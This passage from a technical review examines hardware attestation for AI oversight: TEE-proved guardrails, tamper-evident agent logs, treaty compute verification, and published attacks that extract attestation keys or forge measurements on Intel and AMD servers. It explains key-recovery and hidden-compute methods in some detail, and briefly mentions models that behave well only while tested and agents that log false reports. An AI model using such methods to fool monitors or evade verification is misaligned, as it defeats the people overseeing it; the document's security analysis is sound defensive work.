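Schnabl and colleagues' prototype had no GPU inside the TEE and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They therefore compressed their test model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by storing its weights at lower precision. Their protocol lets a company audit a compressed copy and then deploy the original, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the original. The protocol does not limit how differently the two models may behave, so that has to be tested. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test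 of general knowledge, and the uncompressed one on a GPU scored 58.9%. Their rates of toxic output were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

In Anthropic's design, a small program called the loader is the only part of the inference server that can decrypt anything. It runs only code signed by an internal build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. The build server's key and the reviewers are therefore part of the trusted computing base. The API server that first receives each request is also part of it, because it decrypts the prompt, processes it and encrypts it again. Anthropic says the API server's security is equally important but outside the scope of the post.

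The larger gap concerns the hypervisor. Under Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. But the implementation Anthropic describes uses the hypervisor to separate the loader from the rest of the system, and it relies on the cloud companies to keep the hypervisor and the building secure. Anthropic explains that the technology for sharing encrypted memory between processors and AI accelerators was not yet well established. Anthropic's post introduces the work with the phrase "cryptographically guaranteed", but in the version under construction, part of the guarantee depended on a cloud company's promise. The post also calls the design an early sketch.

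Zhang is the most explicit about its assumptions, listing four. A1 is that the logging program, which the paper calls a kernel, works as described. A2 is that the processor and storage work correctly. A3 is that the AI agents are untrusted and may produce anything. A4 is that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

PunkGo keeps its log as a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains, so changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry is in the log takes only the hashes beside its path to the root. A log of 10,000 entries needs 14 levels, because 2^14 is the first power of two above 10,000, so a proof is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

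However, PunkGo doesn't carry out the actions it records. An agent runs a command itself and reports what it did, then PunkGo checks the report's format and files it. If an agent deletes a document and reports that it edited one, the log will preserve the false report permanently, with a valid proof. If the agent reports nothing, no entry appears. Zhang acknowledges that the log records what agents claim, and compares it to the public logs of website certificates, which also don't check whether each certificate is accurate. The comparison is fair, but it weakens the paper's promise of a complete record of every action, since under A3 the source of the reports is untrustworthy. The log is still useful in a dispute over who claimed what, and when.

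### Tests that stay inside the assumptions

Proof-of-Guardrail reports tests of three simulated attacks. Changing a line of the guardrail's code caused a measurement mismatch in 10 of 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the attestation made the signature check fail in 100 of 100 trials. Changing the response after signing caused a hash mismatch in all of another 100 trials.

These results show that the checking program makes the comparisons it should, which is useful because programmers sometimes leave one out. They provide very little evidence about resistance to attackers. In every trial, the attacker altered something covered by a hash or signature, had no signing key, and faced accurate hardware reports and a working verifier. The mathematics already predicts detection under those conditions, so more trials would have given the same result. No trial involved a copied key, a false measurement,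 a compromised verifier or a dishonest outside service.

Running the guardrail and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer in the TEE than outside it, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The paper reports an average overhead of 34%. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the price of the small server that would have been enough without the TEE.

The paper also measured how well the guardrails did their job. On ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 for unsafe text. This means that 59% of what it flagged was really unsafe, and that it caught 54% of the unsafe text. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

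2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

About 46 of every 100 unsafe texts got past the guardrail, and each could have carried a valid attestation that the guardrail had run. A fact-checking guardrail did better, with an F1 of 0.76 at detecting false claims.

This is one reason the designers say nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. The other is that users can check the guardrail only if its code is public, which also lets a malicious developer study it, find wording it fails to detect, and build an agent that uses that wording. The paper's example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting valid proofs. Attested audits have a similar limit, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well until the test ends still gets a genuine signature on its score.

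Zhang's tests are similar. In one, Zhang submitted five actions to PunkGo and then altered the third directly in the database. Its hash changed, and its proof failed against the original root, which the test had kept. An administrator could alter the entry and recompute the entire tree, and only someone who had stored an older root elsewhere could then detect the forgery. Zhang places this attacker outside the threat model and suggests publishing roots regularly, which PunkGo does not yet do. The administrator of a personal computer is usually its owner, so without published roots the log can protect an owner from an agent but gives a regulator little protection from the owner.

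In another test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which the agent was not permitted to take. PunkGo logged the 15 permitted actions and refused the other five without logging them. This is the intended behavior, and the test counts as a pass. But refused attempts are among the entries a safety auditor would most want to see, and Zhang notes that security logs normally keep them.

### A cloud company that cuts corners and a state that owns the chips

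The security of a leased AI model depends heavily on who owns the machine it runs on. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration, built with the start-up Mithril Security, of a system for leasing a powerful model to a borrower who isn't allowed to see its weights. The model runs in an Intel TEE on the borrower's own computers, and the lender can meter its use and switch it off. The institute suggested that the United States might one day lease models to its allies this way. It also said the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use, partly because certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Such attacks matter here because the borrower has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

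Commercial confidential computing mostly assumes a weaker adversary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry consortium's aim of making attacks on a TEE not "economically or logically viable". Gloria Z describes the typical adversary as a dishonest operator who wants to save money, perhaps by running a cheaper model or skipping a filter. Such an operator could lose customers, its employees may expose it, and it usually has no laboratory for taking chips apart. Locked cages and cameras deter employees who might tamper with the hardware.

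The post, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts this with a treaty that limits AI development. Under such a treaty, the adversary is a state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret. The state has intelligence agencies, and it may also have influence over chipmakers and physical access to the data centres before any inspector arrives. Gloria Z regards extracting keys from hardware as a comparatively easy option for such a state, and thinks it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country. The post's main concern is that the vendors generate and certify the keys.

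Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar view by surveying the engineering literature. He rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He rates remote attestation "near-term" if it builds on today's commercial TEEs, but "requires R&D" if it must withstand a state with physical access. The signature could be the same in both cases, but the second rating assumes a stronger attacker. Ansari assigned the ratings himself from published work, without a panel of experts, and he notes that classified research may be further ahead.

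Ansari argues that a treaty needs only chips on which tampering leaves evidence, rather than tamper-proof ones, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspections to detect cheating it can't physically prevent. A state could open and alter a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

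The argument about scale holds for attacks that alter chips one at a time but is weaker for key theft, since a key copied from one chip can sign reports for any number of machines that don't exist. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register of chips and raising an alarm if one identity appears in two places at once. Ansari rates such registers as near-term, and an attestation scheme for a treaty would have to include one.

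In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Computing power that nobody attests

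A treaty inspector also needs to know whether the machines ran anything besides the attested workload, which no individual attestation can show. The operator's hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the attested one and run a different model in it. The two are isolated from each other by design, so the first cannot report on the second, and the inspector may receive only genuine evidence without learning that the second exists.

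Gloria Z gives an example. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and 1% of this capacity escapes attestation. MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict limit of 10^24 operations. The hidden share reaches it as follows:

10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations per second in total

1% of 10^19 = 10^17 operations per second hidden

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The post rounds this to 100 days. It assumes the hidden chips run at full speed, which large training runs don't achieve. At 40% of full speed, the figure would be about 290 days, still less than a year.

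An inspector would have to account for almost every GPU to rule out a violation. One GPU at full speed performs about 3.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, so 32 GPUs could reach the limit in that time. That is only 0.32% of the GPUs in this data centre, so an inspector who accounted for 99% of them could still miss a violation. The number is the same at a larger site, so with 100,000 GPUs the inspector would have to account for all but 0.03% of them.

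The union bound in the previous section doesn't cover this failure, because the individual claims are all true. The false claim is that together they account for everything the data centre did. Zero-knowledge proofs don't help either, because a proof that one computation was correct gives no information about other computations.

Gloria Z describes several partial remedies. Inspectors could meter the site's electricity and network traffic, which differ between training and ordinary use. At random moments, they could demand a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. They could also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs. Each remedy adds its own meters and sensors to the trusted computing base, although an operator would have to fool all of them consistently. The post lists this problem among those with no settled design.

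### Building verification into the chip

Ammann and Dalrymple argue for new hardware in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. They propose putting a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if anyone breaks in. All the AI chip's data would pass through this processor, which could count operations, confirm that a model had passed a safety test, or check where the chip is. A three-year program costing about $30 million would produce a mature prototype, which industry would then develop further.

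They give two reasons for not relying on software alone. First, zero-knowledge proofs are extremely compute-intensive for AI, though Solberg's system shows that this objection has since weakened for models with public weights. Second, cheap tampering methods can undermine software protections that have no basis in hardware. This applies to monitoring programs but less to zero-knowledge proofs, which remain sound on a tampered server. The problem of hidden computing supports their case better, because a processor that monitors everything entering and leaving a chip could in principle report all of the chip's work.

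The scheme would work only on chips that have a guarantee processor. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Counting from his April 2026 paper, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. He estimates that the small group of companies able to make advanced chips will lose its dominance between about 2032 and 2036, after which governments would find it harder to make every manufacturer include the processor. He found no published study of how much the processor would slow the chip down, and he notes that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

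The essay's design would also require trust in whoever holds the key that signs updates to the processor's firmware, because that party can change what the processor reports. The essay calls for secure updates so that engineers can fix flaws and governments can change the rules. One proposal in Ansari's survey would require a majority of a group of governments to approve certain operations, and a similar rule could apply to updates.

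Ammann and Dalrymple would address the problem of vendor trust by making the design open, so that independent researchers can search it for flaws and backdoors. Open designs already exist for the small security processors that serve as roots of trust. Gloria Z lists several, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and says that some are already in commercial products. Ansari reports that researchers working on the guarantee processor recommend building it from either OpenTitan or Caliptra. Gloria Z was once pessimistic about open chips but now considers them the way forward, and expects that years of attack and repair can make TEEs much stronger.

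An open design mainly reduces the chance that genuine hardware signs a false measurement, since outsiders can check the measuring logic. It doesn't show that the factory built the published design, and Gloria Z notes that manufacturing remains opaque. It also doesn't show who kept a copy of the keys. The post suggests physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from microscopic variations in each chip, so the manufacturer never has to generate or install the key. Somebody must still certify which public keys belong to real chips, and a manufacturer could certify a fake chip's key.

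## Laboratory attacks that extracted attestation keys

In three experiments published in 2025 and 2026, academic researchers extracted secret keys from server processors, which let them forge attestations that passed the vendor's checks. Two of the experiments, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted keys from Intel machines using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The third used only software to recover the secret behind every attestation key of an AMD Milan processor.

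### How repeated values reveal a key

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which it reaches over wires called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, so anyone who taps the wires records only encrypted data, or ciphertext. On current server processors this encryption is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

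Suppose one address holds either "yes" or "no", which always encrypt to 7F2A and C093 respectively. An eavesdropper who records 7F2A, C093, 7F2A can tell that the first and third values were equal, despite being unable to decrypt them. If the eavesdropper also knows that the first was "yes", then so was the third. Intel (2025) describes WireTap in similar terms, saying that the researchers compiled a dictionary from ciphertext back to plaintext for data that can take only a few values, without needing the encryption key.

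A 256-bit signing key has far too many possible values for a dictionary, but signing software works on small pieces of data. Intel and AMD sign attestations with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on a curve by k. To save time, the software can first store multiples of the point in a small table, then look up one entry for every few bits of k. With four-bit pieces, the table has 2^4 = 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and matched each lookup against them. Each match in the four-bit example reveals four bits of k, so 64 matches reveal all of it.

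The private key, d, then follows from one equation. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. ("Mod n" means that the arithmetic wraps round at n, as a clock's does at 12.) Anyone who receives the signature knows r, s and h, so somebody who also knows k can solve for d:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

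With the toy values n = 17, h = 11, r = 5, s = 3 and k = 4, the bracket equals 1. Dividing 1 by 5 modulo 17 gives 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The private key is therefore 7. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

Constant-time signing code, which programmers already use to protect against eavesdroppers, doesn't help here. The code takes equally long whatever the key is, but the ciphertexts on the bus still differ from one table entry to the next.

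Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel introduced it when it moved TEEs to servers and raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. To hide repeated values, a processor has to mix a number that changes with every write into the encryption, and keep track of that number for each block of memory. Doing this for a terabyte adds a lot of overhead.

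### WireTap and TEE.fail

In both experiments, the attacker has the server on a bench and controls its operating system. An interposer, a small circuit board inserted into the memory bus, passes the bus's traffic to a logic analyzer, which records digital signals.

WireTap, published in September 2025, targeted SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Intel's own verification library accepted attestations they forged with the key. It also reports that the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that processes encrypted data, admitted their machine and sent it a secret seed meant only for protected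 machines. A thief with an extracted key could deceive Anthropic's keyserver in the same way.

TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and extended the attack to TDX and DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier research had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyzer, and they argue that a hobbyist could do the same. The Ritual engineer says it takes about 15 minutes.

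The Intel machine the researchers attacked had the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel gives, so the attack did not depend on a missing security update. They extracted the key one level above the attestation key. A small Intel-signed program on each machine holds this key and uses it to certify the machine's attestation keys. With a copy of it, the researchers certified attestation keys they had made outside any TEE. SGX and TDX both depend on this program, so the stolen key undermined both. One forged TDX report verified as UpToDate even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

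The result closest to the running example involved GPUs. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary software inside TDX, and two applications built on it, one of them a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection. The attack needed no stolen NVIDIA key because it used a genuine GPU report from a different computer, along with a forged Intel report that falsely tied that GPU to the workload. An earlier section described this as a weakness of letting the processor lead the attestation, and TEE.fail showed that the weakness can be exploited in practice.

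On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the ciphertext still travels over the bus. The stolen key belonged to a program and was not the chip's own attestation key. However, a thief who stole the key that secures a user's connection could impersonate the attested machine without forging any attestation. The researchers did something similar to Secret Network on Intel hardware, taking a node's private key straight from memory and using it to obtain the network's master key.

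The attackers were skilled academics with no time limit, and they sent the forged attestations to test versions of the blockchain services. Their experiments show that the attack works on genuine, fully updated hardware and how much it costs, but not how many people have used it.

### AMD's versioned keys

On AMD's early confidential-computing processors, each chip signed attestation reports with one fixed key. An attacker could load an outdated firmware version with a known bug, use the bug to extract the key, and then sign reports that claimed the latest version. To guard against this, AMD gave every firmware version its own key in SEV-SNP, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

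The keys come from a hash chain. AMD fuses a secret root seed into each chip, and this is the seed for the highest possible firmware version. The seed for each older version is the hash of the seed for the next newer one. When the machine starts, permanent code in the processor hashes the root seed repeatedly until it reaches the seed for the firmware version it is about to load. It passes that seed to the firmware, erases the newer ones and locks the root seed against reading.

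A toy chip with four versions, numbered 0 to 3, shows why this helps. For the hash function, square the number and keep the last two digits. If the root seed is 37, the chain is:

version 3: 37 (the root seed)

version 2: 37² = 1369, so 69

version 1: 69² = 4761, so 61

version 0: 61² = 3721, so 21

Version 1 of the firmware receives 61. An attacker who takes over this version can square 61 and get 21, the seed for version 0. To get the seed for version 2, the attacker has to find a number whose square ends in 61. There are four (19, 31, 69 and 81), and in general the only way to find them is to try candidates. With two digits that takes a minute. A real seed has 256 bits, or about 10^77 possibilities, and nobody knows a shortcut for reversing a real hash function. But an attacker who has 37 can compute the whole chain.

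AMD's chain has 256 versions, and the signing key draws on three of these chains in sequence, one for each layer of updatable code. AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and versions. The verifier reads the version numbers in a report, downloads the matching certificate and checks the signature. Normally a valid signature shows that the firmware is as new as the report indicates, because older firmware never receives the seed it would need.

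### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin tested whether AMD protected the root seed as well as this design requires. They assumed an attacker who has full administrative control of the server, including the ability to replace its firmware, but never opens the case. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand such an attacker. They ran their tests on EPYC 7413 processors, which belong to Milan, the first generation to support SEV-SNP.

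The attack has two parts. The first part runs the attacker's own code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD can't repair the permanent code in chips it has already sold, and nothing prevents the machine's operator from loading the old, vulnerable firmware again. AMD responded in 2021 by raising the version number of the repaired firmware. The vulnerable version still runs, but it receives only an old seed, like the 21 in the toy chain. Shen and Qin agree that this defense works against the first part alone.

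Researchers found that the chip blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed but not from writing to fuses. Two independent methods of exploiting this gap each recovered the root seed. An earlier team had extracted the same kind of secret by disturbing the chip's voltage, which usually requires opening the server.

Only the signing key connects the version number in a report to the firmware running on the server. An attacker with the root seed can compute the key for every firmware version, so they can write the newest version number into a report and sign it with the matching key. The verifier downloads AMD's genuine certificate for that version, finds that the signature matches, and records the machine as fully patched, although the server may be running firmware from 2021 or the attacker's own code.

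### What a thief can sign

Suppose that the developer in the running example buys one server, extracts its key and puts the server in a cupboard. From then on, a laptop can produce evidence that model M answered after guardrail G had run, while a cheaper model with no guardrail writes the answers on unprotected hardware. All of the verifier's checks pass:

| The verifier's check | Why the forged report passes |
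|---|---|
| The certificates lead to the vendor's root key | The stolen key belongs to a genuine chip |
| The measurement equals the reference value | The developer copied the reference value into the report |
| The firmware is current and debugging is off | The developer wrote both into the report and signed with a suitable key |
| The nonce matches | The developer signed after receiving the nonce |
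| The GPU is genuine and in protected mode | The GPU's report is real but comes from another machine |

The developer can reuse the stolen key to forge an attestation for a different model by copying that model's reference value. But every forgery identifies the one processor named in the key's certificate, so a verifier with a register of chips could notice heavy reuse. To claim a thousand servers without alerting such a verifier, the developer would need a thousand keys, which would take 250 hours of work at 15 minutes each and require access to a thousand real processors.

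A thief who held AMD's or Intel's root key would not face even this limit, because they could certify any number of invented chips, each with a fresh identity, and a register would show nothing unusual. To recover, the vendor would have to create a new root key, reissue its certificates and persuade every verifier to replace the old root. None of the three experiments obtained a vendor's root key. Despite its name, the "root seed" that Shen and Qin recovered is specific to one chip.

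### Does physical access count?

AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail by saying that the attack is outside what their products promise to protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and cites an AMD technical paper that already excluded them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, after WireTap, Intel advised running servers in physically secure places and choosing cloud providers that protect their buildings.

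The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This overstates what the vendors' documents claim. Memory encryption is meant to stop a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, and the vendors had said it would not stop someone who taps a running machine.

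Whether the exclusion matters depends on who is making the claim. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company wants protection from the company's software and curious administrators. The vendors' position is reasonable for this customer because the cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from an attack.

A developer who owns the server can attach any equipment to it, in private and without time pressure. The user wants attestation because the developer might lie, but the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks covers everything this developer would do to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues make the same criticism of blockchain projects, which used TEEs to avoid trusting operators even though the chips' physical security depended on those operators.

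Moving the developer's server into a guarded data centre does not solve the problem if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, because the developer can rent a server there and extract a key from a different one at home. If the developer, or somebody willing to sell the key, has ever possessed a chip the verifier accepts, a developer who wants to lie can almost always do so. By the Bayesian calculation in an earlier section, a passed check should then leave the user about as doubtful as before.

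AMD can't give the same answer to Shen and Qin, because their attack needs no physical access. AMD's public notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls their work a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. The notice covers running unauthorised code on the security processor but does not mention the root seed. Shen and Qin also print AMD's private reply to their finding about the seed, in which an AMD expert saw no need for action because the attacker must first use the older flaw, which AMD had already disclosed.

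AMD's reply is hard to accept. The 2021 fix made the old firmware harmless by denying it the newer seeds, but operators could still load it, and anyone who has the root seed can derive them all. An attacker who controls the server can choose which firmware to load, so the safety of modern firmware does not prevent the attack. AMD is right that the second part depends on the first, but both are possible on a Milan server.

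A vendor may also repair a flaw that its threat model excludes. In late 2025 AMD released updates for a flaw in its confidential-computing firmware, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that flaw outside the threat model too and describes the updates as an extra layer of defence. Firmware is easier to update than memory encryption, which is part of the silicon, and this probably explains more of the difference in what gets repaired than the wording of the threat model does.

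### Revocation and new keys

The simplest remedy is for the vendor to revoke the certificate of the chip whose key leaked. Verifiers that check for revoked certificates will then reject any later forgery made with that key, whatever model or measurement it names. But someone must first discover the theft, and a dishonest developer, unlike an academic researcher, would not disclose it. A forged report is also indistinguishable from a real one. A register of chips makes detection more likely, but it would not catch someone who used one stolen identity for one imaginary server. Signatures dated before the revocation also remain in doubt, because a thief can backdate forgeries.

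After a leak, vendors usually also replace the keys, a process called TCB recovery. The vendor fixes the flaw with an update, the updated machine gets a new key, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. This suits leaks caused by software, because the new key is safe if the update closes the hole. *SGAxe* describes an earlier case in which a flaw in Intel processors let software read an SGX attestation key and pass off fake enclaves (SGX's protected programs) as genuine.

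TCB recovery fails against all three of the newer attacks. Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a machine's owner can extract the new key the same way as the old one, in perhaps another 15 minutes. On AMD's Milan processors, the new key that comes with a higher firmware version is derived from the same root seed, so the attacker can compute it at once without returning to the machine. AMD also lets cloud companies load their own signing keys into its chips, but these are no safer because the versioned key protects them on the way to the chip.

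Once somebody has taken the root seed of a Milan processor, its attestations can't be made trustworthy again, so the only sound course is to revoke all its certificates and stop accepting it. Intel's design leaves more room for repair. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform identity, so statements that others have signed about the old identity no longer apply to it. This helps an honest owner whose machine was attacked by somebody else, but it doesn't protect against an owner who is the attacker.

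### Refusing a whole chip generation

A verifier can also reject every chip of an affected type without waiting for evidence of theft. This is easy for Milan, because AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family and the verifier can stop accepting Milan's. Shen and Qin demonstrated their full attack only on Milan, and later AMD designs block its first part by checking the firmware again after decrypting it. Honest owners of Milan servers would lose the ability to attest and might have to buy new machines. This seems justified for a claim that matters, such as whether a required audit took place, because anyone with administrative control of a Milan server may hold its root seed, and no measurement can rule that out.

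The same policy is useless against TEE.fail, because a verifier that refused every affected processor would have almost none left to accept. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly every server TEE that was on sale at the time.

Two of the proposed defenses require new chips, so servers already in use will keep their weaknesses until their owners replace them. Chuang and colleagues call for research into memory encryption that hides repeated values and still works at the scale of a server, and Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the fuses that hold the root seed. Shen and Qin also suggest mixing a hash of the firmware into its key, so that altered firmware would get a useless key, but AMD could then no longer support returning to older versions.

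### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and its software but not the building they are in. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware binaries for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can start one on a TDX server in a basement. The resulting attestation looks the same as one from a Google data centre, because Google doesn't sign anything that identifies the processors it owns. According to the essay, which is from the first half of 2026, Google was reportedly working on this. Attestations from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro already include a signature from the cloud company.

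*Proof of Cloud*, a 2025 paper with several authors from the blockchain company Flashbots, proposes adding such a signature to Intel's attestation. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, rely on the TPM, the security chip in the server, and assume that the cloud company has certified it. In the stronger version of their design, evidence accumulates as follows:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures the hypervisor and other host software and records the results in the TPM.
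2. A virtual TPM, which serves the confidential virtual machine, creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of this key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks Intel's and the cloud company's signatures, the nonces and the hash, and compares the measurements that appear in both sets of evidence.

This design stops a developer from running the virtual machine at home and forwarding TPM requests to a rented cloud server, because the two sets of evidence would no longer match. Rezabek and colleagues proved this formally and built a prototype on Google's TDX servers. The design does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine at launch and has no equivalent of Intel's registers for measurements taken after launch.

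The proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but a TEE.fail attacker can. Such an attacker could run an approved virtual machine on a rented cloud server, collect genuine TPM evidence there, and then use a key extracted from a server at home to sign a false TDX report containing the right hash and measurements. Both signatures would be valid. The only discrepancy would be the processor's identity, since Intel's certificate would be for the machine at home. To detect this, the verifier needs a list of the processors in the cloud company's buildings. Rezabek and colleagues mention such lists when discussing privacy, but they are essential for defending against stolen keys.

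Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement scheme, the company that runs a server signs a statement about that particular processor, which Intel says lets others establish "who physically controls the hardware". Smaller hosting companies could take part on the same terms as the largest clouds. An engineer at Ritual wrote that the tools had not shipped and that AMD had announced nothing similar. Intel's website now lists a program for generating the endorsements, but operators gain little until verifiers ask for them. An endorsement also covers only ownership. Rezabek and colleagues point out that a rogue insider could run a modified hypervisor on endorsed hardware and attack the virtual machine without extracting the attestation key.

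A group of blockchain projects has started a registry, also named Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a given provider controls a given processor. When the Ritual engineer assessed the registry, these human checks were the only level in operation, and checking processors one by one does not scale. The group plans to add Rezabek and colleagues' design as a second level and continuous monitoring as a third. Every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or began to do so, and none of them now admits a machine based on attestation alone.

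For an AI developer who rents servers, a list of known processors in guarded buildings is the best of these remedies. Anyone with $1,000 and a server could otherwise steal an acceptable key, but the list limits the possible thieves to the staff of a few data centres and whoever handled the chips before they arrived. Rezabek and colleagues assume nobody tampered with a machine before delivery, so a cloud company that bought used processors would weaken the guarantee.

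The remedy fails when the claimant runs the data centre. The claimant might be a cloud company serving its own model or a state bound by a treaty. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could certify privately owned hardware, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. The authority would have to send someone to inspect the enclosures. As long as the memory encryption stays deterministic, the evidence would depend on those inspections as much as on the signatures.

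## Laboratory attacks that made genuine hardware attest to false measurements

A chip can sign a false report without anyone stealing its attestation key. The processor measures a confidential virtual machine at launch and keeps the result in memory. When the machine later requests a report, the processor copies the stored value into the report and signs it. An attacker who can overwrite the stored value can run any software and have the chip attest to different software, in a report whose certificates, signature and nonce are all genuine.

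Four attacks published in 2026 made current server processors attest to false measurements. DDRop used a cheap circuit board against Intel TDX, while Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior used only software against AMD SEV-SNP.

### Encrypted memory without freshness

A nonce shows that a report is fresh, but not that the memory the report relies on is current. Server TEEs encrypt memory without checking that the data they read back is the latest version. Suppose a page of memory holds an entry the attacker chose. The processor overwrites it with zeros, but the write never reaches the memory module. When the processor next reads the page, it decrypts the old entry and continues without an error, because the old ciphertext is still valid.

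Adding a checksum to each block doesn't solve this. As *SecDDR* (2022) explains, an attacker can replay an old 64-byte block together with its old 8-byte checksum, and the two still match. The usual remedy is a tree of checksums, similar to PunkGo's log, with its root inside the chip where nobody can alter it. The processor checks each block along a path to the root. A terabyte contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, so a tree with eight branches at every node would need 12 levels. The extra reads use memory bandwidth and cause delays. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), Intel and AMD left freshness out so that their TEEs could handle large cloud workloads.

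Like TEE.fail, DDRop uses an interposer, but its board makes the memory module reject a write at a chosen moment rather than recording traffic. The board also suppresses the error signal, so the processor does not detect the failure. The parts cost $159 per set at the prices for a batch of ten, excluding labor and research. Installing the board takes one visit of a few minutes to the server, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the machine's start-up firmware, but a TEE is supposed to withstand that. DDRop runs at full speed, whereas the interposers researchers had used to steal keys from this generation of memory were bulky and slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice.

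### A false measurement on Intel TDX

On a TDX server, Intel's firmware, the TDX module, manages the tables that determine which physical memory each confidential virtual machine can reach. Before using a new page for these tables, the module fills it with empty entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues kept those writes from reaching memory, so the page still held old ciphertext, which decrypted into entries of their choosing. A virtual machine they controlled could then reach any physical address, including those where the module keeps its records.

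They used this access in two ways. In one, they launched their own virtual machine and replaced its stored measurement with that of a legitimate workload. The stored measurement was encrypted with the rogue machine's own key, so they could write the new value directly. The TDX module then produced a valid report that gave the legitimate workload's measurement for the rogue machine.

In the other attack, they targeted another user's virtual machine by changing the setting that lets the hypervisor read its memory for debugging. They did not have the machine's key, so whatever they wrote decrypted into random bits, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debugging on. At least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 2^-10, or 99.9%. After reading the memory, they restored the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation did not show the change.

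TDX has two modes for protecting the integrity of memory. The default is logical integrity, and the stronger one, cryptographic integrity, adds a keyed checksum. The stronger mode would stop only one of the two attacks:

| Attack | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on debugging in another customer's virtual machine | Succeeds | Fails |
| Give the attacker's own virtual machine a false measurement | Succeeds | Succeeds |

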